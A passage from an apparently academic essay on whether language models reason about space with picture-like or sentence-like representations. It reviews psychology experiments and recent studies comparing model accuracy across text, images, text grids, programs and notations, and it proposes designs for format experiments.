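The same difficulty is more serious with equations. In *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026) use a story about George, who rides a bus out of town at 20 miles per hour and walks back at 3, taking six hours in all. The matching equation is *x*(1/20 + 1/3) = 6. The two versions have the same solution but are not informationally equivalent. Nobody could reconstruct George or the bus from the equation, and a solver who is given it doesn't have to turn the story into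 algebra. The study's "isomorphic" versions also change the numbers.

### Precedents in psychology

People can find one problem much harder than another with the same structure. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves disks between three pegs and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In the 1970s, John Hayes and Simon turned it into stories about three monsters with globes. In one story the monsters pass globes to each other, and in another they change the sizes of the globes they hold. The problems are isomorphs, meaning that every position and move in one corresponds to a position and move in the other. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, report that the story about changing sizes took people about twice as long. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon compared more versions and found that difficulty differed by ratios of up to 16 to 1, and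 that the original version with disks and pegs was the easiest.

Their explanation is mostly about memory. To check whether a change of size is legal, people have to imagine the new size and compare it with another globe, so they have one more thing to keep in mind at every move. This is a reason for caution about format experiments, because even a very large difference in difficulty may not come from a match with the format of thought. Isomorphs also differ in content, since passing a globe and enlarging it are different events, while more stays constant in the shelf example.

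A 1982 study by Mani and Johnson-Laird is closer to the shelf example. As Payne (1993) describes it in *Memory for mental models of spatial descriptions*, people read four-sentence descriptions of the positions of five objects and judged whether a diagram matched each one. Some descriptions were determinate, meaning they fitted only one layout. Others were indeterminate, because changing one noun left the order of two objects open. In a surprise test afterwards, people saw four descriptions and ranked them by how closely they resembled one they had read. One was the original, one described the same layout in different sentences, and two described other layouts.

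People picked out the right layout, whatever the wording, for 88% of the determinate descriptions but 58% of the indeterminate ones. They ranked the original wording above the reworded version for 68% of the determinate descriptions but 88% of the indeterminate ones. Mani and Johnson-Laird concluded that people remember the layout when a description fits only one, and otherwise remember the sentences. Johnson-Laird argued that no theory with a single kind of representation could explain this crossover.

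Payne ran three similar experiments and found the crossover in none of them. He also pointed out that a single kind of representation could produce it if the reworded descriptions happened to seem more like the originals in the determinate cases. Payne proposed that people remember the steps by which they built the layout. In his second experiment, they recognised the layout 62% of the time when the rewording led to mostly the same steps, and 34% when it didn't. Whether the description was determinate made no appreciable difference.

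Evidence from reasoning has held up better than this evidence from memory. Johnson-Laird and Ruth Byrne gave people descriptions of objects such as a jug, a cup and a plate, and asked about relations the descriptions didn't state. They predicted that the questions would be harder when a description allowed more than one layout, and Payne reports that the number of layouts did predict difficulty.

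These studies measured solution times as well as errors. A language model uses the same layers in every pass, however hard the question is, so experimenters need other measures of ease, such as accuracy, the probability the model assigns to the right answer, or the length of its written reasoning. Written reasoning also lets a model translate between formats, for example by drawing a grid from the sentences. Larkin and Simon set translation aside to see what each format requires by itself, and an experimenter can do much the same by asking for an immediate answer.

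### Varying the content instead

The opposite design keeps the logical form and changes what the problem is about. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used it on both people and language models. In one of its examples, the premises are that all students read and that some readers write essays, and the conclusion is that some students write essays. The argument is invalid because the essay writers might all be non-students, but people often accept it. They are much less likely to accept an argument of the same form that concludes that some students are professors.

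Models including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 showed the same bias as people, judging arguments more accurately when the believable answer was also the logical one. On simpler inferences, such as concluding from "puddles are bigger than seas" that seas are smaller than puddles, the researchers found no significant effect of believability on accuracy. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) cites later work that found the bias in reasoning with several rules of propositional logic.

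This is evidence against the idea that these models reason by form alone, as a strict symbolic program would. We learn little from it about whether their representations are iconic or discursive, because every version of the problem was in sentences. But it matters for designing a format experiment, because a model may guess the answer from what it knows about familiar scenes, whatever the format. The shelves avoid this because their objects have no usual order and the experimenter can swap them around between trials.

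### What each view predicts

None of the views predicts anything about difficulty until we add an assumption about how the model uses its representations. A simple discursive model would store each sentence as a separate statement and combine statements when it needs to. A simple iconic or map-like model would build a layout and read the answers from it. The pairs of objects on the shelves were chosen to separate the two:

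| Pair | Steps apart on the shelves | Sentences needed |
|---|---|---|
| cup and lamp | 1 | 1 |
| cup and vase | 1 | 4 |
| lamp and book | 4 | 1 |
| cup and radio | 6 | 3 |

**Number of premises.** For the discursive model, questions about the cup and the vase should be much harder than questions about the cup and the lamp, because they depend on four sentences instead of one. For the model with a layout, both kinds of question should be about equally hard once the layout exists. All the questions should follow the same description, since a longer description makes any layout harder to build. The experimenter should also shuffle the sentences, because otherwise the distance between the two names in the text could cause the effect.

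The layout model might still make more mistakes about the vase, because an error at any of the four sentences would misplace it. But those mistakes should agree with one another. If the model has put the vase one place too far to the right, its answers should place the vase both above the lamp and to the right of the cup. If a model instead combines the statements afresh for each question, its mistakes need not agree in this way.

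**Distance.** On the discursive view, questions about the lamp and the book should be no harder or easier than questions about the cup and the lamp, since one sentence gives each relation. On the iconic view, distance should matter, but its effect depends on how the model uses the positions. If it compares slightly imprecise magnitudes, it should be harder to tell which of two objects is further left when they are close together. If it has to move through the places in between, questions about distant objects should be harder. Kosslyn's experiments on how people scan mental images tested for the second effect, but the first seems more likely in a language model because attention lets a transformer compare distant positions directly. The researcher has to choose which effect to predict before seeing the results, or any effect of distance would count as support for the iconic view.

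The text grid allows a further test, because a model receives it as a single sequence. If each symbol and line break is one token, the vase is seven tokens before the cup and the lamp is one token after it. A model that has turned the sequence into a two-dimensional layout should find the vase above the cup about as easily as the lamp beside it. If Klein is right that transformers have at most a linear format, vertical neighbours should be harder to find, and widening the shelves should make them harder still.

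**Indeterminacy.** The question here is whether the vase is further left than the book. The answer is yes in both the original and the changed description, and it follows from the last two sentences. For the discursive model, "somewhere to the left" should therefore be no harder than "five places to the left". A model that builds layouts has to either keep track of five layouts, which should make the question harder, or settle on one. If it settles on one, it should get this question right but be too confident about others, for instance by naming what is below the vase when the description doesn't determine it. People also seem to settle on one layout. *Dealing with indeterminacy in spatial descriptions* (2008) reports that when B and C are both to the left of A, people tend to represent only one of the two possible orders.

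**Moving one object.** The experimenter now tells the model that the lamp has moved two places to the right and everything else has stayed put. In a layout, the lamp's new position determines its relations to all the other objects. In the list, two statements need correcting, because the lamp is now three places from the cup instead of one, and the book is two places from the lamp instead of four. A model that corrected only the first statement would put the book 3 + 4 = 7 places to the right of the cup, on a shelf with only six places. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani raise the same difficulty for sentence-like records of baboon ranks.

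A model could also pass this test with a list of coordinates, because it would only have to change the lamp's entry from (2, 1) to (4, 1). Correct updating is therefore evidence against a list of relations between objects, but it can't by itself distinguish a map from a list of coordinates.

### Why the format has to interact with the question

Suppose two models answer questions about the shelves from sentences and from a grid. Some questions ask about a relation that one sentence states, such as how far the book is from the lamp. Others ask about a relation that takes several sentences, such as what is below the vase. These percentages of correct answers are invented:

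| | Sentences | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, stated relations | 90 | 80 |
| Model A, unstated relations | 80 | 70 |
| Model B, stated relations | 95 | 80 |
| Model B, unstated relations | 65 | 80 |

Model A does 10 points better with sentences on both kinds of question. More training on prose or trouble reading the grid's symbols would explain that. Model B does 15 points better with sentences on questions about stated relations and 15 points worse on questions about unstated ones. Its average is 80 in both formats, so a researcher who compared only the averages would conclude that format made no difference.

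The interaction is the advantage of sentences on stated relations minus their advantage on unstated ones:

Model A: (90 − 80) − (80 − 70) = 0

Model B: (95 − 80) − (65 − 80) = 30

A general difficulty with grids can't explain Model B's result, because it would lower the scores for both kinds of question. The result fits the simple discursive model, which keeps the sentences as separate statements and loses accuracy with each one it has to combine. With a grid, it can get the relation between the vase and the cup directly. A model that turned the sentences into a layout would combine them once, before any question, so we would expect its scores from sentences to be lower overall but to vary little between the two kinds of question. The views therefore differ in what they predict about the interaction between format and kind of question, but either could explain a general advantage for one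 format as an effect of practice.

Scores near the top or bottom of the scale can hide an interaction or create a false one. A task with five objects is probably too easy for the strongest current models, which might score close to 100% in every condition. The experimenter would then need to use more objects or a finer measure, such as the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

A mixed-format view allows questions that take more sentences to be harder, as the discursive view does, and it also allows effects of distance and correct updating when an object moves, as the iconic view does. To be testable, it has to specify in advance when each pattern will appear. Mani and Johnson-Laird's account of people does this, and it can be applied to the shelf example. If a model builds a layout whenever the description allows only one, and otherwise relies on the sentences, the number of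 sentences needed to answer a question should matter little for the original description. It should matter much more if the description is changed to say that the vase is "somewhere to the left" of the radio, even for questions that don't involve the vase. If a model always relied on statements, the number of sentences would matter in both cases.

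## What happens when models get the same problem in different formats

Several research groups have given language models the same problem in different formats. Most asked why models do worse with images than with text, or which notation gets the best answers. None set out to separate iconic from discursive representation, but their results still limit claims about internal format and show that many other things can make one format easier than another.

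### Images and text

One way to change the input format is to show a model an image of the words instead of giving it the text. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the two formats in *Reading, Not Thinking*, using seven models and seven sets of test questions. The largest differences were on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, solved 94% of the problems when they were given as text and 31% when they were given as images.

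The model's main trouble with images was that it didn't work through the problems, not that it misread them. Its answers averaged 617 characters with text but only 32 with images. After the model was trained on its own written solutions to text problems, paired with images of the same problems, its score on images rose to 93%. The training changed only the language part of the network, so the output of the unchanged image-processing part must already have contained what the model needed.

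Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-32B, solved 95% of the problems when everything was text and 95% when everything was in the image, but only 4% when the instruction was text and the problem was an image. No account of internal format would predict that drop. More likely, the model learned to give very short answers to this combination, because training data often pair a picture and a typed question with one. Changing only the font could change accuracy by up to 38 percentage points. On questions about real scientific papers, the gap between text and images reversed, with GPT-5.2 answering 52% correctly from the text and 77% from images of the pages.

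Short answers don't explain the whole gap, however. Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, gave four models 500 mathematics problems as text, as images of the text, and as the model's own transcription of the image. Each version came with an instruction to reason. The models' accuracy, in percent, was:

| Model | Text | Own transcription | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 |
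| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 |

The models did about as well with the transcriptions as with the original text. If misreading caused the gap, they would have done badly with the transcriptions too, because those would contain the same mistakes. Lau and colleagues also report that the length of the answers doesn't account for the gap. This seems to contradict Sun and colleagues, but both could be right. Missing reasoning may explain most of a 60-point gap, while a gap of 5 to 11 points remains when models are told to reason. Newer models have a small gap too. Gemini-3.6-Flash scored 82.0% on graduate-level science questions as text and 77.8% as images.

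As a second piece of evidence, Lau and colleagues report that 133 of Qwen3-VL-8B's 144 wrong answers to images were on problems it had transcribed correctly. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model transcribed 484 of the 500 problems correctly, so most of its wrong answers would be on those problems even if misreading greatly increased its error rate. It got 27% of the correctly transcribed problems wrong, and 69% of the other 16.

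These results suggest that a model enters different states when it receives a sentence as text and as an image, and that the difference affects its reasoning, but they don't suggest that the state produced by the image is picture-like. A picture of a sentence is still read as a sentence, so these experiments change how discursive content enters the model and barely test the contrast between iconic and discursive representation.

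Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, came closer to that contrast by replacing words with pictures of what they stand for. In a question about playing cards, for example, a picture of aces replaced the word "aces". They converted 1,516 multiple-choice questions, with an average of four or five pictures in each, and tested 42 models. Every model did worse with the pictures, by 19.6 points on average, with drops ranging from 4.2 points for Gemini-3-Flash to 47.4 for InternVL2-8B. Models trained to reason at length lost 10.1 points on average and the others lost 25.5, but telling a model to reason step by step did not reliably reduce its loss.

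Two controls help to explain the drop. Pictures make the input much longer, so to test whether length was the cause, the researchers restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within a point of the text-only score. They then replaced each word with an image of the printed word, and the gap from the text-only score was much smaller than with pictures of things. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from recognising what a picture shows, before any reasoning about it.

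The two versions are also not quite equivalent, because a picture of a card shows a particular card, while the word "card" doesn't specify the details. Two people asked to pick each picture's intended concept from a few options were right for 92% and 89% of the pictures, so a question with four or five pictures could easily contain a misleading one. The researchers also kept only questions that Gemini-2.0-Flash could answer as text, which probably favours text. When they filtered with GPT-5-mini instead, the ranking of nine models stayed the same, but Gemini-3-Flash's gap grew from 4.2 to 7.7 points.

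Comparing models with people would help show whether the difficulty lies in the pictures or in the models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) adapted three psychological tests for ten models. The models generally did better with text than with images on all three. One test was Raven's matrices, in which the solver works out the missing item in a three-by-three pattern. People scored 81% on patterns made of visual figures, but only 43% or 44% on patterns made of letters, depending on how they had to answer.

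The letter puzzles were not translations of the figures, and they may have been harder. Nine people took the letter version, while the score for figures came from an earlier study of other people. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that people think about patterns in pictures and models think about them in words. In a second test, the same eleven people looked for tokens hidden in boxes in both formats, and the format made no significant difference to their scores. Some models did much better in one format than the other. GPT-5's score rose from 0.631 to 0.989 when the researchers added text to the images, although the text gave no new information about the boxes. This is better evidence that the difficulty lies in the models, but they could still be having trouble reading the images.

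### Drawings given as programs

Text can also describe a picture by giving instructions for drawing it. In a Bongard problem, six drawings follow a rule and six do not, and the solver must decide which group another drawing belongs to. The Bongard-LOGO dataset contains drawings that a computer made from short programs, so each drawing has an exact equivalent in text. The program for a triangle, for example, draws three equal lines with a turn of 120 degrees between them.

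Vaishnav and Tammet (2026), in *Symbolic Grounding Reveals Representational Bottlenecks in Abstract Visual Reasoning*, gave these programs to 12 models. On one class of problems, called free-form, the models averaged 78.1% with the programs and 79.3% with English descriptions of the same steps. Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 50.2% with the images, no better than guessing. They conclude that models fail at such problems mainly because of how the models represent the drawings, not because they can't reason about them.

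However, that comparison involves different models. When the same four image-capable models took both versions, the advantage of programs disappeared: they averaged 62.6% with the images and 62.4% with the programs plus an image of the drawing.

Free-form problems also suit programs unusually well, because their rules are sequences of strokes. A program lists the strokes, while someone looking at the drawing has to infer them. On problems with shapes designed by people, the 12 models averaged only 61.0% with programs. When Vaishnav and Tammet shuffled the strokes in the last program of each free-form problem, accuracy fell from 78.1% to 58.0%, so the models use the order. But we can't tell whether they compare the programs as sequences or work out what the drawings look like, because shuffling changes both the sequence and the drawing.

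### When "text" means code

IsoBench illustrates a further problem with comparing text and images. Its tasks come in text and image versions that carry the same information. One task asks whether a function is even, odd or neither (its parity), and another asks for the maximum flow through a network. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) tested ten recent models on the text, the image and both together. Each version alone led to the same answer as the two together on 80.9% of the parity problems and 54.6% of the flow problems. So the versions are far from interchangeable for these models, at least when they answer without extended reasoning. These figures measure agreement rather than accuracy, so they don't show which version led to better answers.

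Suppose a model judges a function's parity (whether it is odd, even or neither) better from text than from a graph. If the text is a formula or a line of code, such as *x*³ + *x*, the model can replace *x* with −*x* and see that every sign changes, which makes the function odd. An English description of how the curve rises and falls doesn't allow that shortcut. A gap between code and image may therefore reflect an advantage of code over both images and prose. An experimenter would need to test a third version in prose to find out. If the model did as badly with the prose as with the image, the gap would not be evidence that it handles words and pictures differently.

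A model's accuracy can differ between kinds of text by enough to distort comparisons between text and images. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, found that Qwen3-32B solved 100% of a set of logic-circuit problems when they were written as Boolean expressions and 89% when they were written in English. A researcher who compared only the Boolean expressions with circuit diagrams could have mistaken that 11-point difference for an effect of images.

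### Different notations for circuits and graphs

In that study, each circuit had 12 to 16 gates, which combine signals by rules such as "and" and "or". The model had to work out how many outputs would change if one input were flipped. The researchers wrote every problem in 15 notations. Qwen3-32B's accuracy ranged from 12.5% to 100%, and GPT-5-chat's from 20.4% to 100%.

The bottom of that range probably exaggerates the effect, because some of the 15 versions may not be informationally equivalent to the rest. One of the worst notations was a trace of the signals as they pass through the circuit. A trace of one run gives each signal's value, but predicting what happens after a flip also requires knowing how the gates are connected. GPT-5-chat's trace prompts were all 392 tokens long, which would be surprising if they described the connections of different circuits. The model also scored between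 20.4% and 21.3% on all four of the worst notations, as it might if it were guessing.

Accuracy varied even among the better notations. GPT-5-chat scored 100% with English and with Boolean expressions, but 72% with reverse Polish notation, which puts each operator after the things it applies to. The Boolean expressions may have helped because they gave each output in terms of the inputs alone. This leaves out every gate that doesn't affect an output and puts the relevant ones in one place, much as Larkin and Simon's diagrams gather the information a solver needs. So the expressions' success doesn't by itself show that the models use a sentence-like internal format, even though they nest as sentences do. The models also wrote more than a thousand tokens before most answers, so they could translate an awkward notation into a better one as they went.

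The researchers also compared Qwen3-32B's activations for the different notations. In the last layer, the activations formed a separate cluster for each notation, and differences between notations accounted for 97% of the variance. They take this as evidence that the model never arrives at a common representation of a circuit. But the clusters were just as distinct at the input, where the vectors mostly reflect which tokens the prompt contains. The researchers also averaged the activations over each whole prompt, so differences in tokens could hide a smaller part that the notations share.

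Graphs (points joined by links) are a better test because several standard notations for them carry the same information. *GTA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 24 kinds of graph problem. Each graph was written as prose, as more structured sentences, as a list of each point's neighbours, or as a matrix with a row and a column for every point. No notation was best for every model. The gap between a model's scores with its best and worst notations ranged from 1.9 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 9.2 for QwQ-32B.

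Those averages hide a strong interaction between notation and problem. On sparse graphs, which have few links, the models were asked whether the points could be split into two groups with no links inside either group. They averaged 89.9% with prose and 75.9% with matrices. On dense graphs, they had to find the size of the largest set of points that are all linked to one another, and averaged 24.7% with prose and 38.6% with matrices. The interaction is

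(89.9 − 75.9) − (24.7 − 38.6) = 27.9,

which is nearly as large as the invented Model B's in the shelf example.

Differences in the amount of reading can produce this result, although a general preference for one notation can't. A matrix for 20 points has 400 entries however many links there are. Prose needs a statement for each link, so a sparse graph might take 20 statements, while a dense one could take well over 100. Models may do better with whichever notation gives them less to search through. This would also explain why they did badly when circuits, which have few connections for their size, were given as matrices. An interaction can therefore reveal an internal format only if the experimenter also controls how much the model has to read.

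Zhang and colleagues found that the way a problem is framed matters as well as its notation. They rewrote problems by breaking them into subgoals, recasting them as another kind of task or removing incidental detail. Each rewrite had to keep the original quantities and constraints. Eight models averaged 56.0% on the original wordings. The average rose to 83.6% when the researchers counted a problem as solved if a model got the original or any rewrite right.

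That measure gives a model many chances to solve each problem. GPT-4o-mini solved 43.7% of the original problems. It reached 54.8% with six attempts at the same wording, 60.3% with the original plus five ordinary paraphrases, and 76.0% with a fixed set of the special rewrites, so the rewrites do more than add attempts. Accuracy on the rewritten problems rose by 11.0 points when a rule learned from other problems decided which ones to rewrite and how, but fell by 5.6 points when a model chose without that rule.

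The best kind of rewrite depended on the kind of problem, which is what we would expect if different problems called for different representations. But a list of subgoals also shows what to do next, which would help a solver whatever format it used internally. And since nearly all of the rewrites were still sentences or symbols, an advantage for one of them is little evidence about whether the model has anything like a picture.

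### Text grids and sentences

The most relevant evidence comes from comparing sentences with text grids, because both are text but only the grid has a spatial layout. Neither requires an image processor, so difficulties with recognising pictures don't arise. *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* describes such an experiment, with arrangements of up to eight objects. Sentences stated that one object was above, to the left of or diagonally next to another, and the model had to give the spatial relation between two of the objects. The answer always followed from the sentences, sometimes in several steps.

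Six models answered 1,000 questions from the sentences, from a grid, or from both. In a fourth condition, they read the sentences, drew their own grid and then answered. The percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Sentences | Grid | Both | Own grid first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.3 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 91.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.8 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 84.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 | 82.3 |
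| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 83.2 | 83.7 | 66.6 |
| Llama-3-70B | 71.7 | 75.3 | 78.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0 | 39.9 | 55.5 | 36.7 |

Four of the six models did better with the grid than with the sentences, by 4 to 8 points. Practice is unlikely to explain this, since it would favour the sentences. The result also shows that a model can recover two-dimensional relations from a one-dimensional sequence of tokens, although it might do so by counting columns rather than forming a layout. The exceptions were the weakest model and GPT-OSS-20B. GPT-OSS-20B was the only one of the six trained to reason at length, and it may work out the layout in writing.

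Both views can explain the grid's advantage. With a grid, a model that stores separate sentences doesn't have to combine them, while a model that builds an internal layout avoids mistakes in building it. To decide between the two views, we would need to know whether the grid helps more when a question depends on more sentences, but the overall percentages mix easy and hard questions. Separate scores for vertical and horizontal neighbours would also help test Klein's view.

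The models' own grids are more revealing. GPT-4.1 answered 86% of the questions correctly from the sentences, but when it drew a grid first, the grid showed only about half of the stated relations correctly. If it had an accurate internal layout and could copy it out, it should have drawn better. But a poor grid doesn't rule out an accurate layout. People with vivid mental images can be bad at drawing, and a model has to write the top row before it has placed anything below and can't go back to make room.

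The mistakes are more informative, because a model that relies on one faulty layout should make the same mistake in its answer and its drawing. In one condition, the models answered first and then drew a grid in the same reply. For Llama-3-70B, the published percentages imply that the drawing matched about 80% of its correct answers but only 28% of its wrong ones. Across the five models with the necessary figures, the share of wrong answers that matched the drawing ranged from 14% to 40%. This is evidence against the idea that the answer and the drawing usually come from a single internal layout. The evidence is weak, though, because so many of the drawings were wrong that they may be a poor record of whatever layout the model had.

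The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B on 4,000 examples of turning sentences into grids. Afterwards it answered 82.2% of the questions correctly from sentences alone, up from 75.0%, without drawing a grid. When trained on the reverse task, describing grids in sentences, it scored 73.7%. On StepGame, a separate test of directions that contains no grids, training to draw grids raised accuracy by 9.9 points, while training to describe them lowered it by 6.1 points.

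This is the best sign in any of these studies that a model can learn to build something like a layout from sentences. Before the training, Qwen3-30B scored 8.2 points higher with a ready-made grid than with sentences. After practicing drawing, it scored 3.6 points higher with sentences, as we might expect if it no longer needed the objects laid out for it. But part of the reversal came from a drop in its score with grids, from 83.2% to 78.6%, which an internal layout wouldn't explain. The training may have made it better at reading descriptions and worse at reading grids.

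Even the improvement with sentences doesn't require a model to represent a layout. Drawing a grid involves working out a row and a column for every object, so practice could teach a model to keep a list of coordinates instead of a map. The researchers did not test coordinates as an input format, and they note that their measures don't directly reveal the models' internal representations.

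## Whether solving imagery tasks shows picture-like representation

Format experiments change how a problem is presented. Psychologists looking for picture-like representations have more often given people problems they seem to solve by visualising something, then studied how they solve them. Researchers have now given AI models versions of two well-known tasks of this kind.

In 1971, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler asked people to decide whether two drawings showed the same unfamiliar block figure from different angles or a figure and its mirror image. The time people took rose linearly with the angle between the figures, by about a second for every 60 degrees. On the usual interpretation, which *Spatial CAPTCHA* (2025) repeats, people form an image of one figure and turn it continuously until it matches the other. If people instead used a list of statements about the blocks, it would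 not be obvious why a 120-degree difference should take longer to judge than a 60-degree one.

However, discrete steps can produce part of the same pattern. *A Deep Learning Model of Mental Rotation Informed by Interactive VR Experiments* (2025) describes a neural network that uses symbolic descriptions of the figures and rotates them in separate steps. It took 0.71 steps on average at 60 degrees and 1.03 at 120. If every step takes the same time, its solution time rises roughly linearly over that range. But it took no more steps at 180 degrees than at 120, so it can't explain why people are even slower at 180.

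Ronald Finke, Steven Pinker and Martha Farah published the second task in 1989. Participants imagine a capital D, rotate it 90 degrees to the left, and attach a capital J to the bottom centre. The result looks like an umbrella. The instructions don't mention umbrellas, and the first two steps don't reveal the answer, so people seem to need an image they can inspect.

### The letter-combining task in language models

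*Artificial Phantasia* (McCarty and Morales, 2025) used 60 sets of instructions like this. Twelve came from the 1989 study, and the researchers wrote 48 new ones so that models couldn't have learned the answers in training. In one of the new sets, two lowercase o's touch, a third sits on top of them, and a v goes underneath. The resulting picture could be balloons, flowers or ice cream. A hundred people each listened to 15 sets and answered without drawing. Since several answers can be reasonable, 376 other people rated how well each answer fitted a drawing of the result, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("completely"). The researchers averaged these ratings with their own to get the final score.

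| | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3.65 |
| GPT-5 | 3.35 |
| o3-Pro | 3.31 |
| o3 | 3.13 |
| People | 2.85 |
| o3, generating images | 2.77 |
| o4-mini | 2.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.65 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.12 |
| Qwen 3 VL | 1.99 |
| Qwen 3 | 1.58 |

Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and o3-Pro clearly beat the human average. McCarty and Morales also count o3, but its lead was not significant at the stricter threshold they set to correct for multiple comparisons (p = 0.0067, threshold 0.0028). The newest model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro, dates from November 2025, so these scores may understate what current models can do.

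People's 54 "I don't know" answers can't explain the gap. The models never gave that answer, but even if each one scored zero, together they would have lowered the human average by only about 0.1. A bigger difference is that the best models could write long notes, while people had to keep every shape in mind. GPT-5 scored 3.35 on its highest reasoning setting, 2.97 on medium, 2.53 on low and 2.04 on minimal, so it did much worse than people when it had little room to write.

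*Emergent Visual Mental Imagery in Large Language Models* (McCarty and Morales, 2026) also reports that people and models showed radically different patterns of error on a large proportion of the instructions. The models agreed with one another more than people did, though individual people's answers often got higher ratings. Some instructions had two common answers. For example, a balloon with a string and a bow can look like a stick figure if the proportions are wrong. It would help to know who made which kind of mistake, because someone drawing a picture has to give each part a size, whereas a description can list the parts and how they join without giving any proportions.

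### Three explanations for the models' success

McCarty and Morales consider three hypotheses:

- Pure propositional imagery: the model knows about shapes only from text, and reasons about them in a sentence-like format.
- Propositional imagery with visual knowledge: training on images has taught the model more about shapes, but it stores this knowledge in a linguistic format or something like Fodor's language of thought.
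- Pictorial imagery: the model forms and transforms inner pictures.

They favour a propositional explanation because the models worked with text, did better with more reasoning, and did no better when they could generate images. In the 2026 abstract, they use the more cautious term "(quasi-)propositional".

The best evidence for the first hypothesis would be a model that succeeded without ever having received images. But none of the text-only models (Qwen 3, DeepSeek R1 and gpt-oss-120b) matched people, and Qwen 3 scored 1.58, not far above the bottom of the scale. Qwen 3 VL, which accepts images, scored somewhat higher than Qwen 3, but the difference was not significant. All the models that beat people also accept images, and their developers disclose little about how the models were trained, so we can't attribute their success to text alone.

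Choosing between the other two hypotheses is harder, because a correct answer is compatible with several formats. The turned D is a half-disc with its flat side down, and the J is a hook hanging from the middle. A model could store this as a description, a map of where the parts are, or a picture, and any of these could lead it to "umbrella".

The effect of longer reasoning shows that the model solves these tasks partly by writing text. It doesn't show what format the model's activations have while it writes. A model with picture-like representations could also benefit from writing, for instance by describing each image before starting on the next step. The text could also include coordinates or grids rather than only ordinary sentences, and we can't check this because OpenAI and Google don't publish these models' full reasoning.

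The lower score with images is also poor evidence against inner pictures. A separate program, GPT-image-1, made the images for o3, and such programs often make mistakes when they combine parts. If the program put the J in the wrong place, o3 had to interpret an incorrect drawing. With images, o3 scored 2.77 at both medium and high reasoning settings, as we might expect if the drawings were limiting its score.

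McCarty and Morales also mention an alternative to both sides of the old debate. Some psychologists distinguish object imagery, which represents what things look like, from spatial imagery, which represents how they are arranged. The models might work out the arrangement of the letters from text without representing what the letters look like. The resulting representation would be closer to one of Camp's maps than to a sentence or a picture.

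### People who report no mental images

If the letter task required conscious inner pictures, the 1% to 4% of people with aphantasia should fail it. One of McCarty and Morales's participants had the lowest possible score on a questionnaire about the vividness of mental images, but came fifth out of 100 on the task. Of the seven people with the most vivid imagery, four scored well below the median. Across all participants, vividness and performance had a non-significant correlation of −0.17.

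One participant is weak evidence, but other studies also find that people with aphantasia do almost as well as others on many imagery tasks and tend to report using verbal strategies. Success on the letter task is therefore less convincing evidence of inner pictures in people, and so in models too.

People with aphantasia don't necessarily use a sentence-like format. Some researchers think they have mental images of which they are unaware, and others think they lack object imagery but keep spatial imagery. Researchers can't use the questionnaire to decide between these views, because it measures only how vivid people's images seem to them. Summerfield's description of text-only models as aphantasic therefore leaves open whether the models have internal layouts.

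### Whether models find larger rotations harder

Budny, Ghods and colleagues (2025), in *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning*, showed people and four vision-language models pairs of letter-like shapes, one of them rotated, and asked whether the two matched or were mirror images. As the angle of rotation increased, people took longer but lost only a little accuracy. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, lost much more accuracy, especially beyond 75 degrees. For angles up to 90 degrees, the correlation between people's response times and the models' accuracy was −0.88.

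These models do worse on larger rotations, but that doesn't mean they rotate anything. A simpler explanation is that the two shapes look less alike as the angle grows. *Large Vision Models Can Solve Mental Rotation Problems* (Mason, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2025) tested vision encoders, which turn images into vectors and often supply the visual part of a vision-language model. Each encoder processed the two images in a pair separately, so it couldn't turn one to match the other, and a small classifier then compared the vectors. Accuracy still fell as the rotations became larger, which is a good reason to take the simpler explanation seriously.

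Mason and colleagues also rotated one block figure through a full circle. The activations formed a smooth loop that followed the angle in layer 16 of two large encoders, but not in layer 3. This looks like an analogue representation of orientation, similar to the curve that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to track its position in a line. Both are more like a dial, which shows a single quantity, than like a picture.

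A study of perspective-taking shows how misleading a smooth effect of angle can be. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, showed models a person from above, with a symbol such as a 6 on the floor, and asked what the person would see. People are accurate at this task but slow down steadily as the person's viewpoint turns away from their own. The models' accuracy, in percent, was:

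| Difference in viewpoint | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 0–45° | 82 | 45 |
| 45–90° | 51 | 28 |
| 90–135° | 21 | 32 |
| 135–180° | 7 | 57 |

GPT-4o-mini's steady decline looks like the human pattern, but the model was mostly reporting the symbol as it appears in the image, which is correct only when the two viewpoints are nearly the same. The reasoning model o4-mini did best when the viewpoints were nearly the same or nearly opposite. A rule such as "turn the symbol upside down if the person faces the other way" would produce this result, whereas a model that turned an image step by step should do better at 100 degrees than at 170.

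Budny and colleagues found that o3 was almost perfect at their rotation task when it could use software to rotate the images. The whole system manipulates a picture in this case, but the picture is in the software, so o3's success does not show whether its activations are picture-like.

### Accurate angles and wrong answers

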